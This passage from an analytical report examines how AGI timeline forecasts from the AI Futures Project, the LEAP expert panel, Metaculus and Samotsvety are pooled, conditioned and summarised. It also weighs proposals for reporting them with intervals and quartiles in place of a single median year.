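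Kokotajlo's January curve for expert-beating AI passed 10% during 2027 and stood at 27% at the end of 2028. Its steepest year was 2028, and it rose about 12 points in each of the next two years, so it probably rose at least 12 points in 2028. That leaves a 10% to 15% chance before 2028. The lowest of the authors' November figures for the same chance is more than twice that.

The new condition can't explain a jump of this size. Kokotajlo would have had to think a slowdown lasting past 2028 was more likely than not for his 15% chance in January to be equivalent to a 35% chance with the slowdown ruled out.

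The group also checked how surprised it should be. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. A median doesn't show how unlikely a forecast makes such an outcome. Kokotajlo's August median of November 2027 was early by most people's standards, but his model gave little probability to very fast progress in the next few months.

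The surprise, which the model gave a 4% chance, is evidence that the early tail deserved more weight. If a forecaster with a wider range had given the same event a 20% chance, seeing it happen would favour the wider range by at least five to one. But a single surprise doesn't prove that the range was too narrow. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should be surprised this way about once in every 25 such forecasts, and METR's estimate is uncertain, so the true speed-up might be nearer 1.3. The 4% also came from the model alone. In December Kokotajlo had widened his own curve beyond the model's on both the early and late sides, though in August he did the reverse.

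The group then used the model's early tail to make one of its new forecasts. It kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of about 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates were later, because the two figures together implied slower growth between May and November than the runs usually had. Simpler methods that extended recent trends gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

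Fewer than 4% of the runs behind the August forecast matched, so the February date depends on a part of the model that had barely affected its earlier medians. Small errors in the extreme values the authors set for their ranges would hardly have changed the August median, but they could change the February one a good deal. The authors could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong, and they also relied on the simpler methods.

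These dates assume that nobody slows down AI development, which also limits how anyone can test them. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for the industry to pause or slow frontier AI development. If companies did so and no superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

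## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025–2026: medians that assume AGI arrives

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, while a median that the Forecasting Research Institute published in spring 2026 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On that condition, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) had a median AGI date of 2050. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2100. Including those futures moves the 50% year to about 2057 or 2058.

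### Who answers, and what they forecast

The AGI figures come from LEAP's eighth wave of questions, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. ESPAI mostly surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues, while LEAP surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. About 1,400 members of the American public answer as well. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

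About 28% of the people who joined the panel had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with using resources to do as much good as possible, compared with 14% of those the institute invited. Of those who joined, 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences and to make the four fields count equally. They say the weights did not substantially change the results.

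For the eighth wave, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the institute's post instead describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote raises the standard of human performance and drops the cost limit, so it refers to a somewhat different event.

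Each panelist gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, and then the year they would expect this to happen if it did. The institute published the median of these years, so its figure is a median forecast of when the median panelist would accept that AGI exists, rather than when AGI would arrive. An expert who expected AGI in 2045 but thought colleagues would take five years to accept it should have answered 2050.

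### Putting back the futures without AGI

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives the overall chance. This report calculated the last column below, which the institute did not publish.

| Year | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
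|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall curve rises from 40% in 2050 to 60% in 2065. If the rise is linear, it reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058. The real curve probably flattens as it rises, so it would reach 50% slightly earlier.

In symbols, if *q* is the chance of arrival before 2100 and *G*(*t*) is the conditional curve, the overall curve is

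$$F(t)=q\,G(t)$$

and it reaches 50% in the year when *G* reaches 0.5/*q*. With *q* at 80%, that is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast. The correction is larger for later percentiles. On straight lines, the lower quartile moves from 2039 to late 2041, the median from 2050 to 2057 or 2058, and the upper quartile from 2065 to about 2091.

The correction also depends on *q*. If a later wave found the same conditional dates but a different chance of AGI before 2100, only the overall median would move:

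| Chance before 2100 | Conditional median | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2050 | 2053 |
| 80% | 2050 | 2057 or 2058 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2063 |
| 60% | 2050 | 2077 |

The conversion also widens the gap between LEAP's forecast and ESPAI's 2047 date for machines that can do every task. ESPAI's date already allows for people who expect the milestone very late or never, so its closer equivalent from LEAP is 2057 or 2058. The gap is surprising because LEAP's milestone should be easier to meet, and its experts answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. However, the surveys asked different groups different questions, so the gap doesn't show a change of opinion.

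Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. By the same multiplication, their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is 40%, so their overall median is also later than 2047.

### Why the product of two medians is approximate

Murphy and colleagues explain that when they write in LEAP's reports that the median expert gives a 25% chance of something, they mean the median of all the experts' 25th percentile forecasts. The expert who gave the median forecast of 2039 may therefore not be the one who gave the median forecast of 2065, and neither is necessarily the one who answered 80%.

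Multiplying two medians would be exact if the experts stood in the same order on both questions, with those most confident that AGI will come also expecting it soonest. Three invented experts show how far off it can be otherwise. Their chances of AGI before 2100 are 40%, 80% and 99%. Their chances of AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100, are 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and the product is 40%. The true median depends on who gave which pair of answers:

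| | Expert 1 (40%) | Expert 2 (80%) | Expert 3 (99%) | Median overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order on both | 10%, so 4% | 50%, so 40% | 90%, so 89% | 40% |
| Experts 2 and 3 swapped | 10%, so 4% | 90%, so 72% | 50%, so 50% | 50% |
| Experts 1 and 2 swapped | 50%, so 20% | 10%, so 8% | 90%, so 89% | 20% |

The published medians would be identical in all three cases. In the second, the group's overall and conditional medians are both 2050.

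Real experts probably fall nearer the first row, because someone who thinks AGI is close has little reason to doubt that it will come this century. But some may think AGI will come within twenty years or else not for centuries, which would put them early on one question and low on the other. The institute could settle this by multiplying each expert's two answers and taking the median of the products.

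The published quartiles are medians across experts, which amounts to median pooling and hides some disagreement. For example, an earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median lower quartile was 9% and the median upper quartile was 28%. When Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers and averaged the curves, the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, over 40% wider. They warn against reading the 9–28% range as an ordinary confidence interval. Across all questions that allowed the comparison, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. A mean-pooled AGI forecast would therefore probably have a wider middle half than 2039 to 2065.

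### Three readings of one change

Despite its title, the institute's post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* documents a change in the expected impact of AI by 2040, not in the date of AGI, for which it gives no earlier figure. LEAP first asked about that impact in the summer of 2025 and asked again nine months later.

The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels. The institute reported the change in three ways.

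The mean level, which weights each level by its probability, rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times. It rose more among superforecasters, from 7.50 to 7.89, and only slightly among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The institute also reported that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. A point is a whole level, five times the experts' average change, so if every expert had moved up by exactly 0.20, all of them would have counted as staying within a point. The other 26% of participants changed their forecasts by more than the distance from credit cards to electricity within nine months, in opposite directions and in nearly equal numbers.

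The change looks much larger when measured by each expert's most likely level, or mode. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. A small change in probability can shift the mode. If a panelist gives 36% to the decade level and 34% to the century level, moving 3 points from the first to the second raises the mean level by only 0.03 but moves the mode up a full level.

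The 15-point rise doesn't show whether experts' expectations went up or down, because an expert whose top choice dropped from "millennium" to "century" also adds to the 53%. The average probabilities suggest a modest upward shift. In the first wave, experts gave an average 63% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the century and 32% that it would be at least a technology of the millennium, which leaves 31% for the century level itself. In the eighth wave, the corresponding averages were 70%, 35% and 35%. The two groups are not quite the same people, because the averages cover everyone who answered each wave. Still, the average chance of the century level rose by about 4 points, while its share of top choices rose by 15.

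*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that a panel like LEAP may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP removes the noise caused by changes in who responds, since the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. But people also give different answers to the same question on different days, and two rounds nine months apart can't yet separate this variation from real updating. Asking some panelists again after a week or two, when little has changed in AI, would show how much of the 26% is noise.

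### One benchmark, asked in both directions

In the eighth wave, participants also answered two questions about METR's time horizon, defined here as the length of the longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time. Their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were almost the same, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Their median dates for when it would reach eight hours were 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively.

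The groups made similar forecasts for the end of 2026 but disagreed about the pace after that. The public's and the superforecasters' dates for eight-hour tasks, for example, are nine years apart.

The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the other two groups' medians.

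### A share of the panel reported as a probability

LEAP's best-known result from 2025 was a 23% figure for very fast AI progress by 2030, which the institute's first report described incorrectly. The first wave set out three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that seldom solves hard research problems. In the moderate one, it collaborates effectively and can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person up to five days. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best human minds, writes prize-worthy novels and cuts years of research to weeks or months.

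Experts predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their average answers were 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. Murphy and colleagues presented these as probabilities in their report of 10 November 2025, so the average expert appeared to see a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

Readers objected that a share of voters is not a probability. For example, one panelist might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the others to call it rapid anyway. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist would call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. Both could answer 23%, but the first gives the rapid scenario no chance.

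The second panelist's answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Murphy and colleagues score single-number estimates by squared error, which rewards people for reporting the mean of what they expect, and the second panelist's mean is 23%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which is 0% because the panelist thinks it more likely than not that nobody will choose "rapid".

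By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question because experts in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so scoring a forecast requires an agreed way to decide the outcome. They trust the panel's collective judgment more than any one member's. One critic proposed first asking experts for their own probability of each scenario, then asking them to forecast the panel's judgment.

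The corrected description may not fit every answer. The scenarios fill several pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% is probably a mixture of expected vote shares and probabilities.

The scenarios also had to cover every possible future. Even the slow one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes and AI that handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. A panelist who expected less progress could only choose "slow" as the nearest match. The original report still described the 28% as the chance that progress would plateau close to current levels. The institute agreed to clarify that respondents were choosing the best match.

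The 23% is a mean, and the median answer was 20%. Murphy and colleagues use means for questions like this because each person's three numbers add up to 100%, so the means do too, while the medians may not. For example, if three people split their answers among slow, moderate and rapid as 50–30–20, 20–60–20 and 10–30–60, the medians are 20, 30 and 20, which add up to 70.

Another 23% in the same report is the share of experts who expect AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by scoring at least 90% on it by the end of 2030. An expert is counted if their median forecast was at least 90%, so one who saw a 45% chance of saturation would be left out and one who saw a 55% chance would count in full. The average probability of saturation could therefore be well above or below 23%.

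## Metaculus and Samotsvety: quartiles and medians of group forecasts

Unlike LEAP, which questions a paid panel, the forecasting site Metaculus lets anyone with an account answer. Its main question about AGI has been open since August 2020, and most people who cite it give only the median date. In early December 2026 that date was 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in February 2025, although the forecast had swung by more than three years in between.

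### How Metaculus combines its members' curves

A member answers a "when" question by drawing a probability curve. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, explain how this works. Several of them worked at Metaculus. The member moves sliders to set the centre and width of a bell-shaped hump (a logistic distribution), and can add up to four more humps with different weights. The site then takes a weighted average of everyone's curves:

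$$F(t)=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n F_n(t)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n},\qquad w_n=e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the position of a member's latest forecast, counted from the oldest (1) to the newest (*N*). This is mean pooling with more weight on newer forecasts, especially in a large group. If all of the roughly 1,900 people who have answered the AGI question still had an active forecast, the newest 60 or so would have half the weight. McAndrew and colleagues weighted everyone equally in their own study.

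Metaculus's general FAQ describes the community forecast as a median weighted by recency and "fairly insensitive to outliers". That fits yes-or-no questions, where each member gives a single probability. On date questions, the site averages members' probability curves, so a confident minority can pull the result towards its view. If Ana, Ben and Carla from the first section were asked whether AGI will arrive before 2030, their median answer would be 10%. If the same three people drew curves for when it will arrive, the pooled curve would give a 21% chance of arrival before 2030.

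The mpox forecasts also show a weakness in the lower tail. A week before the question's deadline, Canada had already recorded 260 cases, yet the pooled forecast gave a 10% chance that the final total would be 38 or fewer, which was impossible. The AGI question is open to the same error, because some members' curves may still assign probability to AGI arriving in years that have already passed. Recency weighting should limit this, but any probability left on past years makes the lower quartile and the median too early.

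Metaculus staff choose whether members draw their curves on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, and this choice may distort the late tail. McAndrew and colleagues found that forecasts drawn on a logarithmic scale had very long upper tails, which the members may not have intended.

### What a question page displays

The Metaculus page for a date question leads with a "current estimate", which is the median, given to the day. The graph and a table also show the lower and upper quartiles. To find the chance of AGI before 2030, a reader has to switch the graph to its cumulative view.

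The table also gives the probability beyond the end of the question's range. For the main AGI question, the range ends in December 2199. In February 2025, the community gave a 1.7% probability to AGI arriving after that date or never, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By comparison, the median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2100.

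Metaculus's main AGI question requires a single system to pass four tests, including one of general robotic ability. A separate question about "weakly general" AI has easier tests and an almost identical title. At the end of October 2025, the median was October 2027 for the "weakly general" question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and June 2033 for the main question. Comparing an old median from one question with a new median from the other would show a shift of several years even if no forecasts had changed.

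### Quartiles and medians from 2020 to 2026

The next table tracks forecasts on the main question over time. Figures marked "about" are interpolated linearly between published points, and dashes mark dates for which only a median is available. The October 2022 row comes from Epoch AI's review of AGI forecasts, which gives the probability of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100 and the years by which that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, instead of quartiles.

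| Date of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | – | 2032 | – | – |
| October 2021 | – | 2047 | – | – |
| October 2022 | about 2029 | 2039 | 2070s | 29% |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | about 48% |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | about 32% |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 | – | just under 50% |

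The median's largest change in the table is a fifteen-year delay between August 2020 and October 2021. It then fell to 2036 in spring 2022, rose to 2039 by October, and fell again over the winter in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A forum post from March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, puts it at roughly 2033. A community forecast can also change because its members change, and the number of forecasters grew by about a quarter in the month around the spring 2022 drop.

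From October 2022 to February 2025, the median AGI forecast moved nine years earlier, while the lower quartile moved only two or three. Near-term views also changed, with the chance of AGI before 2030 rising from 29% to about 48%. The lower quartile moved little because the cumulative probability curve is steep in the late 2020s.

Between February and October 2025 the forecast reversed direction and moved later, and this time a quartile moved much more than the median. The upper quartile moved more than seven years later, the median a little over three and the lower quartile two. The probability of AGI, however, fell most at the earliest dates. The chance of AGI by October 2028 fell about 15 points, from roughly 40% on the February curve to 25% on the October curve. The chance by June 2033 fell 10 to 14 points. The chance by June 2045 fell only about 8, if the February curve is extended with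 a log-logistic shape, which also reproduces the 1.7% beyond 2199. The upper quartile still moved furthest because the curve is so flat there that a small fall in probability shifts the date by years.

The passage of time explains part of the delay, as it did between the ESPAI rounds. The February curve gave about a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of October. Ruling out those months alone would have moved the lower quartile about a year later, which is half of its actual shift. It would have moved the median by between a year and a year and a half, and the upper quartile by under two years, compared with an actual shift of seven. Most of the delay at the upper quartile was therefore a real change in the forecast.

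### The same median in February 2025 and December 2026

In early December 2026, the current estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, compared with 4 April 2030 in February 2025. Someone who looked at the page only on those two occasions would conclude that the community hadn't changed its view.

But an unchanged view would have produced a later median. The February 2025 curve gave about a 26% chance of AGI by December 2026. Once those 22 months had passed without AGI, the remaining 74 points had to be scaled up to 100%, which moves the median to the date at which the old curve reached 63%. That date is mid-2034 with linear interpolation and spring 2033 with a log-logistic curve. The same adjustment lowers the chance of AGI before 2030 from about 48% to about 30%.

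The community instead gave a median of April 2030 and a little under a 50% chance of AGI before 2030. The median date had not changed, but it was three or four years earlier than the old forecast implied it would be by then. The wait until the median had fallen from just over five years to a little under three and a half.

In the third comparison, with October 2025, the median is more than three years earlier. All three descriptions are correct, and readers need the date of the earlier forecast to know which one a headline is based on.

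The robotics test may help explain why the Metaculus median remained in 2030 when the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The AI Futures Project's milestone requires no physical skill.

### Samotsvety's two forecasts

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites. Eli Lifland, later of the AI Futures Project, co-founded it. The team's record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year, so it is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AGI decades ahead.

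In September 2022, Samotsvety (2022) published the pooled answers of eleven members, who gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. It dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and took the geometric mean of odds of the rest. It gave no percentile years. In January 2023, Samotsvety (2023) published eight members' individual answers with both kinds of number, and led with the simple mean. The "just over 50%" and "around 2060" in this table are calculated from the published figures:

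| | September 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | – | 31% |
| Chance by late 2042 | 32% | just over 50% |
| Chance by 2050 | – | 63% |
| Chance by 2100 | 73% | 81% |
| 10% year | – | 2026 |
| 50% year | around 2060 | 2041 |
| 90% year | – | 2164 |

Samotsvety described the earlier probabilities as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That description fits the 8-point rise in the chance by 2100. But the chance by late 2042 rose by nearly 20 points, which more than doubled the odds, and the implied median moved about two decades earlier in four months. Readers could not easily notice the change in the median because none was published for 2022.

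Some of this shift may reflect a change in definition. In 2022 the members answered a question from the FTX Foundation, a charitable fund, about AI that would transform the world as much as cheap AI able to replace all human labour. In 2023 AGI meant AI that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it apart from a very knowledgeable human. Samotsvety told its forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter. It attributed the change in the forecast to other things, including more time spent on the question, more use of recent AI systems, and less reliance on general base rates. The 2022 and 2023 groups of forecasters were very similar.

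The change of pooling method explains almost none of the shift in the forecasts. Applying the 2022 method to the eight answers from 2023 gives 30%, 64% and 82% for 2030, 2050 and 2100, each within about a point of the mean.

One headline figure in the 2022 post is an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The 2023 figure for AGI by 2100 is also 81%, but without that assumption, so comparing the two directly would misleadingly suggest no change.

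The 2022 post also gives separate figures for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined. They were more sceptical than the full group about AGI within 20 years, giving it a 26% chance against the full group's 32%, but less sceptical about AGI by 2100, giving it 77% against 73%.

### Eight people, ranked differently by each statistic

In the individual answers from 2023, which member of the team looks most bullish also depends on the statistic. F1 had the latest 10% year of the eight forecasters, 2028, but also the earliest median, 2034. F4 gave a below-average 26% chance of AGI by 2030 but the highest chance by 2100, 93%.

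The members agreed closely about the early tail but hardly at all about the late one. Their 10% years all fall between 2025 and 2028, while their medians run from 2034 to 2060. Six members gave 90% years, which range from 2075 to 2250. The other two gave none because they thought there was a 10–20% chance that a catastrophe would prevent AGI from ever arriving.

Samotsvety's mean 90% year of 2164 excludes two of the eight members. If they are counted as later than everyone else, the median 90% year falls between 2200 and 2250. The 50% year of 2041 is also a mean, pulled later by two answers, 2050 and 2060. The median 50% year is 2038.

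Samotsvety also published what it called 95% confidence intervals, calculated as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the members' answers. For the 50% year, the interval is 2024 to 2059. It measures how far the eight members' medians differ and, like the ESPAI confidence band, is not a range in which AGI will arrive with 95% probability. For the 90% year, the interval begins in 2008 because the method extends it equally far on both sides of the mean.

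### Atkinson's recalculation

David Atkinson recalculated Samotsvety's forecast while updating Epoch AI's review. Atkinson fitted a gamma curve to each member's answers, much as the ESPAI team did, and combined the curves by the geometric mean of odds. The review shows that the input was the 2023 forecasts, because it describes eight forecasters and the Turing-test definition and notes that it had replaced the 2022 numbers. The review's figures match Atkinson's except at 2050, where they differ by one point.

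| | Samotsvety, mean | Samotsvety, geometric mean of odds | Atkinson, fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Chance by 2050 | 63% | 63% | 59% |
| Chance by 2100 | 81% | 82% | 89% |
| 10% year | 2026 | – | 2024 |
| 50% year | 2041 | – | 2043 |
| 90% year | 2164 | – | 2104 |

The method changes the late tail far more than the median. It moves the 50% year two years later and the 90% year sixty years earlier. The gap is smaller in probability but follows the same pattern. The probability changes by 8 points at 2100 and 4 points at 2050.

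In the early tail, the direction of the change depends on the statistic. Atkinson called the new forecast a little more aggressive in the short term. That is true of the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, which is two years earlier than in Samotsvety's forecast. But the probability of AGI by 2030 fell from 31% to 28%. The new fitted curve rises sooner and then more slowly, so it crosses Samotsvety's in the late 2020s.

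The middle column separates the two steps of the recalculation. Using the geometric mean of odds on the members' stated probabilities raises the 2100 figure only from 81% to 82%. The other seven points come from replacing the stated answers, including those of the two members who thought AGI might never come, with gamma curves, which always reach 100%. The geometric mean of odds then gives extra weight to any fitted curve that is close to certainty by 2100.

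The fitted curves also produce dates that conflict with the members' own forecasts. All eight members put their 10% year in 2025 or later, but the recalculated group forecast reaches 10% in 2024. Six of the eight put their 90% year after 2104 or said they would never reach 90%.

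## Proposals for reporting a forecast, and objections to them

The Samotsvety member with the earliest median year for AGI also had the latest 10% year, so no single number could have fairly summarized that member's forecast for every reader. Several people have proposed better ways to report a forecast. These proposals are easier to judge if we know what the reader has to decide.

### Matching the statistic to the decision

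Someone who starts a long project needs to know the chance that transformative AI will arrive before the project has had its effect. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and influence people. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect from it. He once thought there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

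In symbols, a project that would be worth *V* on paying off at time *t* has an expected value of

$$V\,(1-F(t))$$

where *F* is the cumulative curve. This treats the book as worthless if AI comes first and equally valuable whenever else AI comes. Both assumptions are rough, but the formula shows which number matters, and it isn't the median.

The invented forecaster from the first section gives AGI an 18% chance of arriving within five years, so a five-year project keeps 82% of its value. Update A leaves the median at 2040 but lowers the project's remaining value to 70%. Update B moves the median four years earlier but lowers the remaining value only to 77%. An author who followed the median would worry more about Update B, although Update A reduces the project's value more.

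The median does suit someone who must be ready by some date and loses as much from each year of being late as from each year of being early. Suppose a government is choosing when to have an emergency plan in place. Putting it off by a year costs *u* if AGI has already arrived, and saves *o* if it hasn't. Waiting is worthwhile until the two balance, which happens in the year when

$$F(t)=\frac{o}{o+u}$$

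One proposal is to report the best year to prepare for, given the harm of being ready too early or too late. If each year late is as bad as each year early, that is the median year. If each year late is four times as bad, it is the year by which the forecast gives AGI a 20% chance of having arrived. This method can handle the possibility that AGI never arrives, because that only counts as AGI not having arrived by a given year.

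| | Original forecast | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2040 | 2040 | 2036 |
| Value kept by a five-year project | 82% | 70% | 77% |
| Best year to be ready, if lateness costs four times as much | mid-2032 | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Range from 10% to 90% year | 2030–2100 | 2028–2100 | 2030–2100 |
| Range from lower to upper quartile | 2033–2060 | 2030–2060 | 2032–2060 |

A campaigner trying to influence a particular US president needs the probability for each term. Ord reads Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve as giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that fits only that term does not cover the other 65% of the probability.

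Ord guesses that when a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce its benefits, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives early. Good options often differ several-fold in value, so a 20% loss needn't change their order. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests that people also avoid long projects because they can imagine the regret of finishing a manuscript just as AI arrives. That regret would be real, but it is weak evidence about whether writing the book was a good decision.

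### Why a single year misleads

Ord objects to single numbers partly because of how the public interprets them. He thinks most people take a named year as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they will take it as a median. He expects this to hurt the reputation of AI forecasters in 2027, because so many people heard of the scenario named after that year.

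Ord also thinks that some arguments about timelines are between people describing different parts of the same distribution. People who are worried or excited about AI say that the world could change within a few years. They may not expect it to, but they think the possibility is too important to ignore. More cautious people say that ten or twenty years is more likely than a few. Ord accepts both claims. His own distribution has a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years and a median of 2038, so two people could share it and still appear to disagree.

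### An interval instead of a year

Ord proposes reporting an 80% interval, which runs from the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving to the year by which it has a 90% chance. His own interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He would rather see the whole probability curve, and in the interview he calls an interval the lay version of it. If he had to sum up the date in a few words, he would say "We don't know". He imagines a policymaker reading Kokotajlo's curve to mean that AI could come any time from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that window.

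The 80% interval shows the early risk that a median leaves out, but it can miss a change in the middle of the distribution. In the table above, update B moves the median by four years and leaves the interval unchanged.

The late end also shifts a lot. In the essay, Ord described Kokotajlo's interval as running from one year to about 25 years away. By the July 2026 interview it ran from nine months to 14 years. Ord put the median at about four years both times. A newspaper comparing the intervals could report that Kokotajlo's latest plausible date had come forward by a decade, although the curve is so flat there that a modest change in probability would move the date that far.

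Forecasters may also have thought least about the late end. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, suspects that the AI Futures Project has studied fast scenarios much more closely than slow ones. He isn't sure what its late dates represent, since a technical obstacle and a war that destroys civilisation would both delay AI but call for very different plans. Ord doubts that the group has wars in mind. He thinks many forecasters mostly describe when people could build advanced AI if nothing got in the way.

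Ord would prefer forecasters to predict when AGI will actually exist. If governments agree to wait, a researcher working on a slow but safer approach gains years. And a forecaster who assumes no interference can always say afterwards that the forecast didn't apply. Wiblin defends forecasting when AGI could be built, because that date is the deadline for deciding whether to go ahead at all. The two dates are useful for different questions, so a forecaster could publish both, along with the chance of a deliberate delay.

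### Two probabilities and the spread of opinion

Adamczewski makes a similar proposal for the ESPAI survey and offers three ready-made descriptions. The longest gives the years by which automating all tasks or occupations has a 20% and an 80% chance of being feasible, 2048 and 2103. It also gives the range of probabilities from the middle half of experts for each date, such as 1% to 60% for 2048. The second keeps just the two years and their probabilities, and the shortest describes full automation as most likely to become feasible between those years.

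Adamczewski urges people to use even the shortest version rather than the 50% year alone. But the shortest version omits the probabilities, so a reader could easily conclude that AGI won't arrive before 2048, when the forecast gives a one in five chance that it will. The middle version describes a 20% chance as "unlikely", which is accurate but may reassure people more than it should.

The two-year format also depends more on the pooling method than the 50% year does. Switching the merged ESPAI answers from median to mean pooling barely moves the 50% year, but it makes the 20% year about a decade earlier and the 80% year later. The recommended dates therefore depend on the choice that Adamczewski is least sure of. Anyone using this format should name the pooling method and be especially wary of comparing survey rounds that used different methods.

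### Three numbers or five

Readers of Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed how to present a distribution to people who don't think in distributions. One suggested giving the lower quartile, median and upper quartile, or adding the 5th and 95th percentiles to make five numbers. The reader's precedent was American college admissions, where applicants and their parents seem to cope with the range covering the middle half of admitted students' test scores.

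Reporting three numbers would have shown both of the invented updates, since the lower quartile moves three years in update A and the median moves four years in update B. Reporting five adds less than it seems to, because few people have a real opinion about their 95th percentile, and anyone who thinks there is more than a 5% chance that AGI never arrives has no 95th percentile date to report.

The college comparison is weaker than it looks. An admissions range shows how scores varied among students who took the test, while a forecaster's quartiles describe one person's uncertainty about one event. Readers used to admissions ranges may well mistake the quartiles for a range of expert opinions.

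Another approach is to give a range for the median itself. A commenter in *what would your preferred state of the timelines discourse be?* argues that someone with no reason to favour one of two values over the other should report the whole range between them. This shows how imprecise the median is, but "a median between 2040 and 2050" sounds a lot like a prediction that AGI will arrive in the 2040s.

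### Whether readers can follow an interval

The reader who had asked Ord how to talk to ordinary people was not convinced. He had told friends that AI might transform the world between 2030 and 2040, and they found this vague and unhelpful. He guessed that three numbers would confuse over 90% of people even more, but he was open to giving just the two quartiles.

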